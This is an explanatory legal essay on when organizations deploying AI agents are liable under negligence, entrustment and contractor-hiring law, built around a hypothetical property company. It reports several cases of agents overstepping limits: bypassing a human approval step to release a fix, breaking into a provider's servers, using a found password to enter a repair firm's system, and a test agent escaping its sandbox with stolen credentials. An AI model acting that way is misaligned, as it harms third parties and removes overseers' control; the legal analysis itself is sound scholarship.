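# When an organization should be responsible for what its AI agent does

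## What a deployer is and how the law can hold it responsible

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and take actions through tools to reach a goal someone has given it. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI agent for its own purposes, such as answering customers, writing code, placing orders or paying bills. When the agent injures someone or costs them money, the victim cannot sue the software, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. The victim will often sue the deployer instead.

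Few such disputes have reached the courts, so lawyers in common-law countries, where judges make much of the law by deciding cases, argue from older rules, such as those on handing dangerous things to other people and on hiring contractors. In 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) consulted a working group of more than 20 local lawyers. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports that most of them thought existing law could deal with many cases, though victims would have great practical difficulty proving them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales* (July 2026) came to a similar view. According to Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind that statement, its main conclusion is that English common law already has the tools it needs (*Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*).

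### What makes software an agent

No major statute or treaty contains a settled definition. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and finds many descriptions but no widely adopted, binding one. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, comes close to the definition above but reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents divide up a task. Osmond and Jego reject a similar distinction by the EU's data protection supervisor, arguing that a single model with tools and a goal already qualifies. They seem right for questions of liability, since one agent with control of a door lock can shut somebody out.

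An AI agent works in a loop. A large language model, a program that generates text from patterns in its training data, receives the goal and produces a next step. Ordinary code carries out the step, perhaps by searching a mailbox or sending a payment, and returns the result to the model, which produces another step. Osmond and Jego argue that software is an agent because of this loop and the tools it can use, not because its model is sophisticated. A smaller, older model that can write to a live database may do more damage than a state-of-the-art model that only writes text, which can change nothing by itself. People choose an agent's permissions, meaning the data, accounts, tools and actions that are technically open to it, and these permissions largely determine what harm it can do.

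The IMDA group singled out autonomy, planning and action through tools as the features that matter for liability. Autonomy is how far the system runs without a human between the instruction and the outcome. The fewer people in between, the harder it is to say whose decision the outcome was. Planning means the agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, chooses among ways of doing them and tries another when one fails, so it may pursue the goal in a way nobody had in mind. Action through tools distinguishes an agent from a chatbot, whose answer does nothing until a person acts on it.

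A case the IMDA group discussed shows all of these features. A company's agent had fixed a fault in the company's software and was ready to release the fix. Release required the consent of the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. This was an approval step, a point at which the agent is supposed to wait until a person agrees. The agent found a way around the step and released the fix anyway.

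The IMDA group noted that many agents combine a model, whose choices vary from run to run, with fixed rules on which tools it may use. A deployer may therefore be able to block certain actions in advance, even if it cannot predict what the agent will do next.

### A property company and its agent

A hypothetical property company manages 40 apartment buildings with 3,000 tenants. It has bought an AI agent that answers tenants' messages, orders repairs, pays contractors and controls the heating and the door locks. The agent takes 2,000 consequential actions a month, meaning actions that can cause loss or injury if they are wrong. Two hundred of them, or between six and seven a day, are irreversible.

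One night the agent turns off the heating in an apartment block, and a tenant falls ill. It also finds a password in an old email, uses it to enter a repair firm's booking system, and cancels other customers' jobs.

The heating was part of the agent's work, and the company had connected the controls for that purpose. The repair firm's booking system was not part of that work, and the agent got in with a credential that happened to be within its reach. The tenant was physically harmed, while the repair firm and its customers lost time and money.

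The password incident closely resembles a hypothetical from the IMDA group. A personal assistant agent has to sign its user up for a class at midnight, but it cannot reach a document it needs because a cloud provider is down for maintenance, so it breaks into the provider's servers. The user had told it to ask before any high-impact action, but she was asleep. The group could not rule out that everyone involved had taken reasonable care and the break-in still happened.

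### The companies behind the agent

An agent usually depends on several businesses, each of which controls a different part of it. The table slightly simplifies the IMDA group's categories.

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the underlying AI model | The maker of the model that plans the agent's steps |
| Tool supplier | Supplies functions that the agent can call | The maker of the software link to the heating and locks |
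| System provider | Builds the model and tools into a working agent and supplies it | The firm that sold the agent |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own purposes | The property company |
| User | Gives the agent instructions or requests | Staff and tenants who write to it |
| Third party | Suffers harm, having neither deployed nor supplied the agent | The sick tenant, the repair firm and its other customers |

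These are roles, and one party can hold more than one. A developer that also sells a finished agent is a system provider as well, and a tenant can be a user at one time and an injured third party at another. Osmond and Jego raise this problem with the EU's AI Act, which assigns most duties either to a "provider", who develops a system, or to a "deployer", who uses it. Suppose the property company had downloaded a free model, written the loop itself and connected it to a live database. It would then have made the decisions that turned a text generator into an agent. Osmond and Jego find no clear rule in the Act for harm from a system assembled this way. The label would matter less in a negligence case, because the IMDA group started from what each business could control and what it could reasonably have done with that control.

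Contracts divide much of the risk within the chain. The property company can bargain with the system provider over who pays for what, though a small customer may have to take the terms on offer. Ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so outsiders get no benefit from those terms. The tenant may have rights under a lease, but the repair firm's other customers have no contract with the property company and can recover from it only through tort, the law of civil wrongs that exist independently of any agreement.

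### Where the American rules come from

In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case. Lawyers consult Restatements, books in which a private organization, the American Law Institute, sets out the case law of a field as numbered rules with commentary. The American Law Institute (2025) says a Restatement reflects the law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court". The second half of that phrase leaves room for reform. According to the ALI Adviser, the institute's website, drafters look for the majority rule, then for recent trends, the rule that fits best with the rest of the law, and the rule with the best results. They may depart from the majority rule if they explain why. A section of a Restatement is therefore good evidence of the law, but its rule may not be the one most states follow.

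The American Law Institute's Restatements of the law are not binding. *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) points out that no legislature enacts them, yet courts in every US jurisdiction rely on them, in nearly 10,000 decisions by Balganesh's count. They give judges concise rules, developed over years by specialists, for questions on which their own state may have little precedent. In a Minnesota case on FindLaw, for example, a trial court deciding a claim over the careless choice of a contractor took its test from section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the second edition of the institute's work on civil wrongs.

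Balganesh thinks courts too often parse a Restatement as if it were a statute. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California relied on the wording of a Restatement section on interference with movable property to decide that unwanted mass email to a company's server was not a trespass. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court warned in 2015 that modern Restatements "must be used with caution". Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2757* (2019), Restatements "are not controlling" in cases that Texas law governs.

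No Restatement deals specifically with AI agents, so anyone who applies one to an AI agent today is arguing by analogy from sections about cars, guns, employees and contractors. A judge is free to reject the analogy. In October 2024 the American Law Institute's council approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and its participants were still meeting to discuss a draft in June 2026. The institute writes Principles, unlike Restatements, mainly for legislatures, agencies and private bodies, and for courts only where a field is so new that it has little established law.

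### The elements of negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care toward someone who was owed it. The claimant must prove all four elements: a duty, a breach, causation and recoverable damage.

The first question is whether the deployer owed the person harmed a duty of care, because no one owes a duty to everyone for every kind of harm. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes the general American rule, from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, that a person ordinarily owes reasonable care "when the actor's conduct creates a risk of physical harm". That rule easily covers cold rooms, but the repair firm's customers, whose bookings were cancelled, would need another basis for a duty. Singapore's courts ask whether the damage was reasonably foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough,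 and whether there is any policy reason against imposing a duty.

A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the care a reasonable person or organization would take in its position. The test is objective, so a property company cannot defend itself by showing that its managers sincerely trusted the agent if reasonable managers would have checked its work.

Causation is the link between the breach and the harm. Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the failure of the defendant, here the company. The tenant may easily show that the agent turned off the heating and that the cold made them ill. But if the complaint is that the company never tested the agent, the tenant must also show that a proper test would probably have led the company to prevent the shutdown.

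Finally, the damage must be of a kind the law compensates, the claimant must prove its amount, and the damage must not be too remote. In general, the type of harm must have been foreseeable, but the precise way it came about need not have been. A reasonable manager might foresee that a cold building could make people ill without foreseeing the steps that would lead software to switch the heating off.

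### Whose fault, if anyone's

Negligence in this form concerns the deployer's own carelessness. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter of an online torts textbook, gives the ordinary corporate examples of officers who set a careless policy and supervisors who hire or train staff badly. The Restatement (Third) of Agency calls this "direct liability". Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the idea to AI agents and look for fault in how an organization selects and supervises them. Two older claims, negligent entrustment and negligent selection, also belong here. Negligent entrustment is giving a thing to someone when one knows, or should know, that they are likely to use it dangerously. Negligent selection is failing to take reasonable care to choose a competent contractor or employee. In all of these claims the careless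 act is a human's, so the claimant does not have to show that software can be careless.

Under vicarious liability, a company may also be responsible for a wrong that someone else committed. An employer, for example, pays for an employee's careless driving on the job even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver perfectly. Calling software an "agent" is not enough to extend this rule to it, because the word has separate histories in computer science and law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) traces the computing term to programs that perceive and act, and the legal term to a consensual relationship between people. The definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires one person to ask another to act on their behalf and the other to consent, and software does neither.

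Whittaker concludes that under English law nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, although an employer can be liable for an employee who uses one wrongfully. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with a program, so the law should judge the program's conduct by an objective standard and hold whoever uses it responsible. This is a proposal, and the English position shows that courts need not accept it. More narrowly, a company can be held responsible where it has a non-delegable duty, which means it remains liable for how the duty is performed even after carefully giving the work to someone else.

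Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Product liability is often strict for those who make or sell defective goods. So is liability under the old English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, where a landowner had to pay for the flooding of a neighbor's mine after water burst from a reservoir. Some members of the IMDA group likened an agent that departs from its instructions to escaping water. Others doubted that an AI agent is "dangerous" in the sense the rule requires.

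At present the deployer's own carelessness is the firmest of these grounds, since it requires no new view of what software is. It also requires the most from the victim, who has to identify a particular failure by particular people. The tenant who fell ill might have to show that the company was careless to let an agent control the heating at all, to buy this agent, to leave it untested, or to let it act at night with nobody watching. An alternative would be to make the company pay simply because its agent turned off the heat. In the case of the cancelled jobs, the failure may have been leaving a working password in a mailbox that the agent could search, but it is also an open question whether the company owed any care to strangers whose only connection with it was a shared repair firm.

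## Deciding whether to hand the task over: the law on entrusting dangerous things

An organization can be careless before its agent does anything, by handing over a task it should have kept. Ayres and Balkin want the law to regulate the risks that organizations create by choosing to use AI. Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) treats deployment as a deliberate human act, because somebody picks the setting, the audience and the safeguards. Negligent entrustment, an old common-law rule, covers a similar choice.

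The rule goes back to *Dixon v. Bell*, an English case of 1816. A man sent a young girl to fetch a loaded gun, and the plaintiff's son was accidentally shot. The court upheld a verdict against the man because he knew the girl was too young for the job. American courts adopted the rule in the 1920s, after mass-produced cars arrived. The Connecticut Supreme Court recounts this history in *Soto v. Bushmaster*, a decision about a gunmaker that appears in Remington's *Appendix to Cert Petition* (2019). The court describes entrustment as an exception to the general rule that nobody is liable for what other people do.

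### The elements of negligent entrustment

Two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts set out the rule. Under section 308, which Penn State's *Negligent Entrustment* quotes in full, it is negligent to permit someone "to use a thing or to engage in an activity" under one's control if one knows or should know that the person is likely to create an unreasonable risk of harm to others. Section 390 covers anyone who supplies a chattel, meaning a movable thing, to a person they know or have reason to know is likely, "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise", to use it in a way that risks physical harm.

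In *Martell v. Driscoll* (2013), the Kansas Supreme Court divided a negligent entrustment claim into four elements: the defendant entrusted movable property to someone, that person was incompetent to use it, the defendant knew or had reason to know this, and the incompetence caused the injury.

Entrusting something usually involves keeping some control over it. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, argue that the duty comes from the owner's continuing power to allow or forbid the thing's use. That explains why most states that have considered the point do not treat the outright sale or gift of a car as an entrustment, whatever the seller knew about the driver. A deployer would meet even this narrow definition of entrustment, since it can normally withdraw an agent's access at any time.

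The official comment on section 390, which the Kansas Supreme Court quotes, describes several kinds of incompetence: belonging to a class "notoriously incompetent to use the chattel safely", lacking the necessary training, having misused such things before, and being able to use the thing safely but tending to misuse it. The section can apply even when the thing itself is in perfect condition.

Section 390 uses the phrase "reason to know", while section 308 uses "should know". In the Restatement, a person has "reason to know" a fact if the information they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it, and "should know" a fact if reasonable care would have led them to discover it. A company that never looked into its agent's record is therefore safer under section 390 than under section 308. Courts do not always distinguish the two phrases, and the Connecticut court's summary of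 the tort uses "knows or should know".

The last element excludes harm that the incompetence did not cause. If a drunk driver is waiting at a red light when another car hits him from behind, lending him the car does not make the lender liable for the collision.

The law also differs between states. Many have adopted section 390, according to *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, Everytown Law's guide to lawsuits over guns. *Elements Defined*, a handbook chapter, reports that a South Carolina court refused to adopt either section. Florida goes further than the Restatement and makes a car's owner pay for the driver's negligence even if the owner was not at fault in lending the car. The Florida District Courts of Appeal (2022) trace this doctrine to 1920.

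Section 19 of the Restatement (Third), on physical and emotional harm, is much broader. Under it, conduct can be careless if it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else, so entrustment becomes one example of ordinary negligence. Goldberg and Zipursky, working from the 2005 draft, object that this section and two related ones create a general liability for "negligent enabling" that the cases do not support. A person who cosigned a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could then have to pay for the friend's crash. But the Illinois Supreme Court rejected an entrustment claim against a father who had cosigned his son's loan, and other courts have rejected claims against banks that financed cars for bad drivers. If a plaintiff relies on section 19 against a deployer, the deployer will probably reply that the section is a proposal for reform.

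### A car, a gun and a pistol

According to the complaint in the Kansas case, Leroy Driscoll let Travis Driscoll drive his car although he knew that Travis had a suspended license, several drunk-driving offenses and a habit of drinking almost every day. Travis failed to yield while turning onto a highway and was seriously injured in the crash. Unusually, the claim was on behalf of the unfit driver himself. The court adopted section 390, held that even the recipient of a car can sue the person who supplied it, and sent the case back for trial. It assumed the allegations were true without deciding whether they were.

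In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (2016), a Supreme Court of Missouri case, Janet Delana had phoned a gun shop and asked its manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. She gave the daughter's full name, birthdate and social security number, and explained that the daughter had bought a gun there a month earlier and tried to kill herself. Two days later the manager sold the daughter another gun, and within an hour the daughter had killed her father with it. One of the defendants testified that he told employees never to refuse a buyer who passed the background check. The court let the entrustment claim proceed, holding that section 390 covers sellers as well as lenders, but did not decide whether the shop was liable.

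An older case went the other way. In *Turner v. American District Telegraph* (1920), which the Connecticut court discusses in *Soto*, a security company gave a loaded pistol to an employee, who started a fight with a customer's night watchman and shot him. The company was not liable for entrusting the pistol, because there was no evidence that it knew or should have known that the employee was reckless. The gun shop, by contrast, had received a detailed warning about one particular buyer.

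### Using an unfit instrument

Entrustment requires a recipient, but a less famous provision, section 307 of the first Restatement of Torts, applies without one. Under that section, it is negligent to use "an instrumentality, whether a human being or thing", if one knows or should know that it is so "incompetent, inappropriate, or defective" that using it creates an unreasonable risk of harm to others. *Harvey v. Corr*, a 1960 case about an old car, quotes the rule, and the Restatement (Second) kept it under the same number.

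Section 307 covers both persons and things, so a court could hold the deployer to the same standard without deciding which of them an AI agent resembles more. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) considers AI largely like a traditional product for purposes of liability, while others compare agents to employees.

The car in *Harvey* was thirteen years old. Somebody had oiled and greased it from time to time, but there was no evidence that anyone had ever inspected it, and the court thought ordinary prudence required inspections at reasonable intervals. An owner who had never checked for faults could not rely on not having heard of any. The instrument need not be as dangerous as a car. The Ohio Court of Appeals (1944) cited the same section in a case about a restaurant customer who took a plate of waffles from a waitress to help her.

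The word "inappropriate" suits AI agents particularly well, because an agent may have no defect and be good at most of its work but still be the wrong thing to put in charge of a boiler. But *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that there is no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents, and a judge might prefer to ask only whether the deployer took reasonable care.

### Is the agent the gun or the child?

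The law of entrustment could apply to an AI agent in two ways. The first treats the agent as the dangerous thing and the staff who operate it as the recipients. Suppose the property company lets an untrained temporary manager give the agent orders about the door locks. The manager types "secure the building", and the agent locks everyone out. The company would be responsible for giving a powerful tool to someone it knew could not manage it, as it might be for giving that person the keys to a crane.

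This version stays close to the old cases because the recipient is a human being. But it adds fairly little, since the company is already vicariously liable for its staff's carelessness at work. The claim matters mainly where an employee was acting outside the job or was too inexperienced to be at fault. It also does not cover the cold apartment block, because nobody was giving the agent instructions that night and no employee's incompetence turned off the heating.

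The alternative is to treat the agent as the unfit recipient, and the passwords, money and machinery as the dangerous things. The company is then responsible for what it chose to hand over, given what it knew or should have known about the agent. This describes the heating failure far better, because the company connected the controls on purpose and could have disconnected them at any time, and the harm came from the agent's unfitness to use them.

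The legal wording fits AI agents poorly, though. Sections 308 and 390 both assume that the recipient is a person. Section 390 also requires a chattel, meaning a movable object, and courts enforce that requirement. In *Wilson v. Gurney* (2026), a mother had left her house in the care of her eighteen-year-old daughter, whose party grew to as many as 100 people. An intruder shot a guest who was helping to remove him. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court refused to extend negligent entrustment to houses and land. A password is not a movable object either, and the law often treats a boiler fixed to a building as part of the building. The injured guest had relied only on section 390, so the court did not decide whether section 308, which refers to activities, might reach further.

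Liability is also doubtful when someone only pays for the dangerous thing. In *Vince v. Wilson* (Vermont, 1989), the court allowed a claim against a woman who had paid for her grandnephew's car knowing that he abused drugs or alcohol, had no license and had failed several driving tests. But Goldberg and Zipursky place that case at or beyond the edge of the doctrine, and most of the decisions they collect reject liability for only providing the money.

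A further problem is that the property company never meant to give its agent the stray password that let it into the repair firm's booking system. Courts have faced a similar problem with car keys. In one case that Goldberg and Zipursky describe, a mother left her keys on a table at home and her son stole the car. The judge held that she had not entrusted it to him. In another, the owner's brother-in-law had borrowed the car before and could easily get at the keys, and the court held that a jury could find that the owner had entrusted the car to him. A forgotten password in an old email looks more like the mother's keys. If the company had let the agent log in to other systems with whatever passwords it found in the mailbox, the case would look more like the brother-in-law's.

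Treating the agent as the recipient better describes what a deployer does wrong, and section 307 puts that description in a better legal form. Under section 307 the company is using an instrument, so there is no need to treat software as a person or a password as a chattel. This approach also avoids much of the objection to "negligent enabling", which is that a driver or a gunman is responsible for his own wrong, so the law should hesitate before holding someone in the background liable. When an AI agent causes the harm, there may be no such person between the company and the harm.

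### What the deployer has to know

An AI agent can be excellent at most of a task and fail oddly at the rest, so a manager who knows only its overall score could wrongly think it fit for the whole task. If the property company's agent gets 20 of its 2,000 consequential actions wrong in a month, it is right 99% of the time. But if 40 of those actions involve door locks, and all 20 mistakes are among them, it gets the locks wrong half the time.

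Under the existing cases, a deployer's general knowledge that AI agents sometimes misbehave is not enough to make it liable. Similarly, everyone knows that drivers sometimes crash, but an owner is not liable merely for lending a car. In *Soto*, the court firmly insisted on more specific knowledge. Families of victims of the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued the companies that had made and sold the rifle, arguing that the companies could foresee that such rifles would reach dangerous young men. The court replied that most states require knowledge about the particular person who directly receives the weapon. The buyer was the gunman's mother, and nobody alleged that she was likely to misuse it.

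According to Trial News, the court thought that relying on a whole category of likely users would come close to outlawing commercial sales of such weapons. Thirteen law professors, including Michael Green, one of the drafters of the Restatement (Third), had supported the families in the *Soto Amicus Brief* (2017). The court's worry also applies to software. If using an agent were negligent simply because agents can go wrong, using any agent for anything important would be negligent.

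Still, *Soto* concerned strangers further down a chain of sales, whereas a deployer gives access directly to a system it has chosen and can examine. The comment on section 390 also allows knowledge about a class to count if the class is notoriously bad at using the thing being handed over. For example, a gun owner doesn't have to test a particular six-year-old before refusing to hand over the gun. General knowledge about agents should therefore be enough when it concerns the relevant task and the failure is common. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that negligence claims against users will become more relevant as the dangers of agents become better known, for example if it became common knowledge that agents insert security flaws into code at random.

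Hilbert describes an incident that tests where this line falls. A cybersecurity agent escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of an unrelated company, over four and a half days and about 17,600 recorded actions. Its operators had disabled some of its safeguards to measure what it could do. A property manager who read about this would learn that an agent may use credentials nobody meant it to have, which is a good reason to look for passwords in the mailbox. But the incident is weak evidence that a different agent, with its safeguards on, is unfit to answer tenants' messages.

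Evidence about the same product deserves more weight. Two customers running the same version of an agent are using the same model, so a failure at one may well recur at the other if the tools and instructions are similar. They are more alike in this respect than two drivers of the same age, who may have little in common. A notice from the system provider that this version has ignored approval steps is closer to Janet Delana's telephone call than to a newspaper article about mental illness. After such a notice, the company could not safely rely on the agent's good score on a general test, since the claim in *Delana* went ahead even though the buyer had passed her background check.

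Under a "should know" standard, a deployer can be at fault for not inspecting its agent at all, so remaining ignorant of the risks may not protect it. *Turner* gives some support to the view that ignorance is safer, since the security company escaped liability for lack of evidence about what it knew or should have known. *Harvey* supports the opposite conclusion, and it is the better guide for a business that uses a complicated machine every day.

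### Financial and other losses

Negligent entrustment developed through cases about shootings and car crashes, and section 390 applies only to physical harm, so it could help the sick tenant but not the repair firm or its customers. Many complaints about agents are likely to resemble the repair firm's. *Acting with AI* (2026) gives examples of agents that allegedly committed their users to large sponsorship payments or published damaging material that nobody had reviewed. Herbosch notes that only a small fraction of AI applications involve physical harm.

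Sections 307 and 308 give only limited help to a claimant with a financial loss. They refer to "harm" without the word "physical", but they describe careless conduct, and the claimant must still show that the deployer owed them a duty of care against losing money. For now, the entrustment cases support claims by people whom an agent physically injures, and offer much less support to anyone else.

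### Which tasks to keep

These rules suggest that a deployer should first decide, task by task, whether to hand the work over. It should not hand over a task if it knows that the agent fails at it in ways that could seriously hurt someone. It should also keep a task if one mistake would be grave and hard to undo and no practicable trial could show that such mistakes are rare enough. If the only problem is that nobody knows how well the agent performs, the deployer should wait until it has a record of this agent doing this work in conditions like its own, as a parent waits to lend the car until a child has learned to drive.

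Refusing to delegate can also be a mistake. An organization should compare using the agent with what would happen otherwise, since people also misread messages and forget to check boilers. An agent that makes occasional errors may be safer than an office where nobody answers the phone after six.

The property company can let the agent answer most tenant messages from the start. If the agent gives someone the wrong day for trash collection, the company can apologize and correct the mistake. But tenants also use the same inbox to report gas leaks and broken heating, and some of those without heating are old or ill. An agent's skill at writing helpful replies is little evidence that it can recognize an emergency. Until the company has evidence that it can, a person should read any message that might report an emergency.

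The main danger with the heating is that the agent turns it off, which in January can put someone in the hospital. Turning it up a few degrees by mistake only wastes some money. The company could therefore reasonably let the agent report faults and restart a failed boiler, but leave shutdowns to its staff. If nobody is on duty at night, keeping the agent away from the whole system might be more careless, because a failed boiler may leave the building cold until morning. If the company had kept shutdowns for its staff, the tenant in the example would probably not have fallen ill.

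The company should be most cautious with the door locks. Opening a door to the wrong person exposes a tenant to theft or assault, and locking a tenant out at midnight leaves them on the street. The agent might be allowed to let in a plumber who has a confirmed appointment once it has a good record. But the company should never delegate the decision to lock a tenant out, because the need should be rare, the harm is immediate, and a member of staff can easily make the decision. Since the company has already connected the locks, it would also have to remove the agent's ability to lock a tenant out, because an instruction not to do so might fail.

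## Choosing the agent: the law on hiring contractors

Once the property company knows which tasks it will hand over, it has to choose an agent to do them. The closest body of law covers choosing an independent contractor. This is a person or business, such as a plumber or a trucking firm, that does a job for a client but decides how to do it.

### When a client answers for a contractor

A client is ordinarily not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. The English Court of Appeal applied this rule in 2026 in *Stephanus Bernardus Burger v Risk Solutions BG Limited & Anor*, a judgment on the National Archives' website, which quotes an older description of the rule as "trite law" (settled law). Burger had sued over the conduct of security staff at a pub. According to *Vicarious liability and independent contractors*, a note by the law firm CMS, his judgment against the security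 company was worthless because the company no longer existed and had no effective insurance, but the pub company still did not have to pay.

The usual justification is that the client has no right to control how the contractor works. The job is the contractor's own enterprise, so the contractor should prevent the risk and bear or spread its cost. Justice Long (2006), in *Puckrein v. ATI Transport, Inc*, gives this explanation for the Supreme Court of New Jersey, along with the exceptions that the state recognizes. One of them makes clients liable for hiring an incompetent contractor. (Separate rules on non-delegable duties and inherently dangerous work can make even a careful client liable.)

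Section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts states the exception for careless hiring. A client is liable for physical harm to third parties if it fails to take reasonable care to employ "a competent and careful contractor" to do work that is dangerous unless done skillfully, or to perform a duty that the client owes to third parties. The official comment defines competence as having the knowledge, skill, experience and equipment that the particular job requires. In New Jersey, the claimant must prove that the contractor was incompetent for that job, that the client knew or should have known this, and that the incompetence caused the harm.

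Section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency has a similar rule for employees and other human agents. It makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling them. The notes to the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions on hiring add that a skilled worker can still be unfit because of a reckless disposition. Similarly, an AI agent that is very good at its work may also tend to take forbidden shortcuts.

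### The checks that courts expected

In 1998 a truck with at most 54% of the braking it needed ran a red light in New Jersey and killed Kevin and Alecia Puckrein. BFI-NY, a waste company, had hired World Carting to haul glass residue. The truck belonged to ATI, a firm with the same owner as World Carting, and had neither valid registration nor insurance. BFI-NY's transport manager testified that "we just assumed" haulers had whatever papers they needed. Justice Long held that a company in the business of moving waste by road had to ask at least about registration and insurance, because a hauler without them had no right to be on the road. The court sent the case back for trial.

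The same court, the Supreme Court of New Jersey, had reached a different result eight years earlier in *Mavrikidis v. Petullo*. A service station had hired pavers, and their overloaded truck hit a car on the way to the job. The court held that the station was not liable, because the poor state of the trucks did not show that the men were bad at paving. The judges disagreed about whether bringing the hot asphalt was part of the job. Whether a contractor counts as competent therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the work. A deployer should describe an agent's work broadly, so that it covers the heating as well as the messages.

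How much a client has to ask about a contractor also depends on who the client is. In *Puckrein*, the court said that a casual shipper may assume its carrier obeys the law, but a company whose main business is transport may not.

A client may have to investigate a contractor further because of its public safety records. In *Schramm v. Foster*, which Judge Motz decided in 2004, the freight broker C.H. Robinson had hired a small trucking firm to carry a load. The driver, who had exceeded the legal limit on driving hours, pulled out across a highway, and a teenager's pickup went under the trailer. The firm was too new to have an official safety rating, but a federal database had scored its drivers at 74 and later at 70.63, on a scale where 100 is worst and 75 counts as deficient. Goorevitz, one of the defense lawyers, writes in a paper also titled *Schramm v. Foster* that the broker had confirmed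 the firm's insurance and operating authority, checked that it had no adverse rating, and already used it for about 191 loads without incident. The judge nevertheless held that reasonable care included checking the database, and that a marginal score "implies a duty of further inquiry". A jury would have to decide whether the broker had been careless.

C.H. Robinson was also a defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his parked tractor-trailer. The truck's carrier had only a "conditional" federal safety rating, allegedly because of deficiencies including its driver qualifications, maintenance and crash rate. The court held unanimously that federal trucking law does not block claims against brokers for negligent hiring, and cited section 411 for the duty underlying those claims. It did not decide whether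 C.H. Robinson had been negligent. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, added that brokers who act reasonably and use reputable carriers should be able to defend themselves. He also acknowledged that brokers are often badly placed to compare carriers' safety, and that consumers will pay part of the cost of more checks. Buyers of AI agents could make similar arguments about the difficulty of comparing agents' safety and the cost of checking them.

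English courts have been more lenient. In *Naylor (T/A Mainstreet) v Payling* (2004), a door attendant injured a customer at a club. The local authority had licensed the door staff, and the Court of Appeal held that the owner did not have to inquire further, even about the contractor's insurance, except in exceptional circumstances. This limited the view most of the court's judges had taken in *Gwilliam v West Hertfordshire Hospitals NHS Trust and Others* (2002), that a hospital should ask about the insurance of a firm running a fairground attraction on its land. The hospital had asked, so it was not at fault.

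New Jersey seems to treat insurance as part of competence when the law requires it for the work. Truckers must have it, and in 2015 the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed a negligent-hiring claim against a medical facility that had given privileges to a doctor without the required malpractice insurance. In *Mavrikidis*, however, the pavers' money troubles did not make them incompetent at paving. There is no general insurance requirement for AI agents, so a deployer that never asks whether its supplier can pay is probably unwise rather than negligent.

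### Who has to prove the careful choice

In all these American cases the injured person has to prove that the client chose carelessly. Section 831 of the German Civil Code instead puts the burden of proof on the principal. Someone who uses another person for a task must pay for damage that person unlawfully causes while doing it. The principal can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care in selecting the person and, where the work called for it, in supervising them and providing equipment. It can also avoid liability by proving that the damage would have happened even with that care.

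Suppose the property company kept no record of why it bought its agent. Under section 411, the sick tenant has to show that a careful buyer would have rejected the agent. The missing record makes that harder, though the managers may admit under questioning that they checked nothing, as BFI-NY's staff did. Under a rule like section 831, the company would probably lose because it had no record. Deployers in both countries therefore have good reason to write down what they checked and when, but the reason is much stronger under the German rule.

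Section 831 of the German Civil Code covers helpers who work under the principal's instructions, so it usually excludes independent contractors. An AI agent that follows a deployer's instructions is more like a helper than a contractor. But the section refers to a person, so a German court could extend it to software only by analogy.

### How far an agent resembles a contractor

A contractor may have a license, usually has a reputation, and owns assets that a court can order it to hand over. An AI agent has none of these, and it runs no business that could prevent accidents or spread their cost. This undermines the reason for the starting rule. If the property company runs the agent through its own accounts, it should not escape liability by calling the agent an independent contractor, because there is no contractor to sue instead. The system provider is a business, but it sold the company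 a tool and does not manage the company's tenants.

If the property company instead hires a building-management firm that uses its own AI agent to answer tenants, the firm is an ordinary contractor and is itself the deployer. Section 411 then applies to the property company directly rather than by analogy. A careful client would ask the firm how it chose and supervises its agent.

For a company that runs its own agent, the contractor cases are useful mainly for showing what a careful buyer checks. The most important difference is that no authority licenses AI agents to manage apartment buildings. The club owner in *Naylor* could rely on the local authority's approval, but the buyer of an agent has to gather the same assurance from several sources.

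| Check | What the property company would ask | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for the task | Can it tell a gas leak from a dripping tap in our tenants' messages? | The deployer, by trying it |
| Published evaluations | How did the underlying model do in independent tests? | Outside testers |
| Known incidents | Has this agent, or another using the same model, exceeded its authority? | Public lists, the developer, the system provider |
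| Disclosed limits | Which uses does the supplier warn against? | The system provider and developer |
| Security record | Has the supplier had breaches, and how quickly did it fix them? | The system provider |
| Ability to pay | What insurance and assets does it have, and does the contract cap its liability? | The system provider and its insurer |

Only the deployer can properly judge whether the agent is fit for the task, because the supplier has never seen the deployer's buildings, tenants or old emails. Questions about assets and insurance apply only to the supplier. The answers also affect the deployer's finances, because a promise to reimburse the deployer for tenants' claims is worth little if the supplier is as short of money as the security company in *Burger*.

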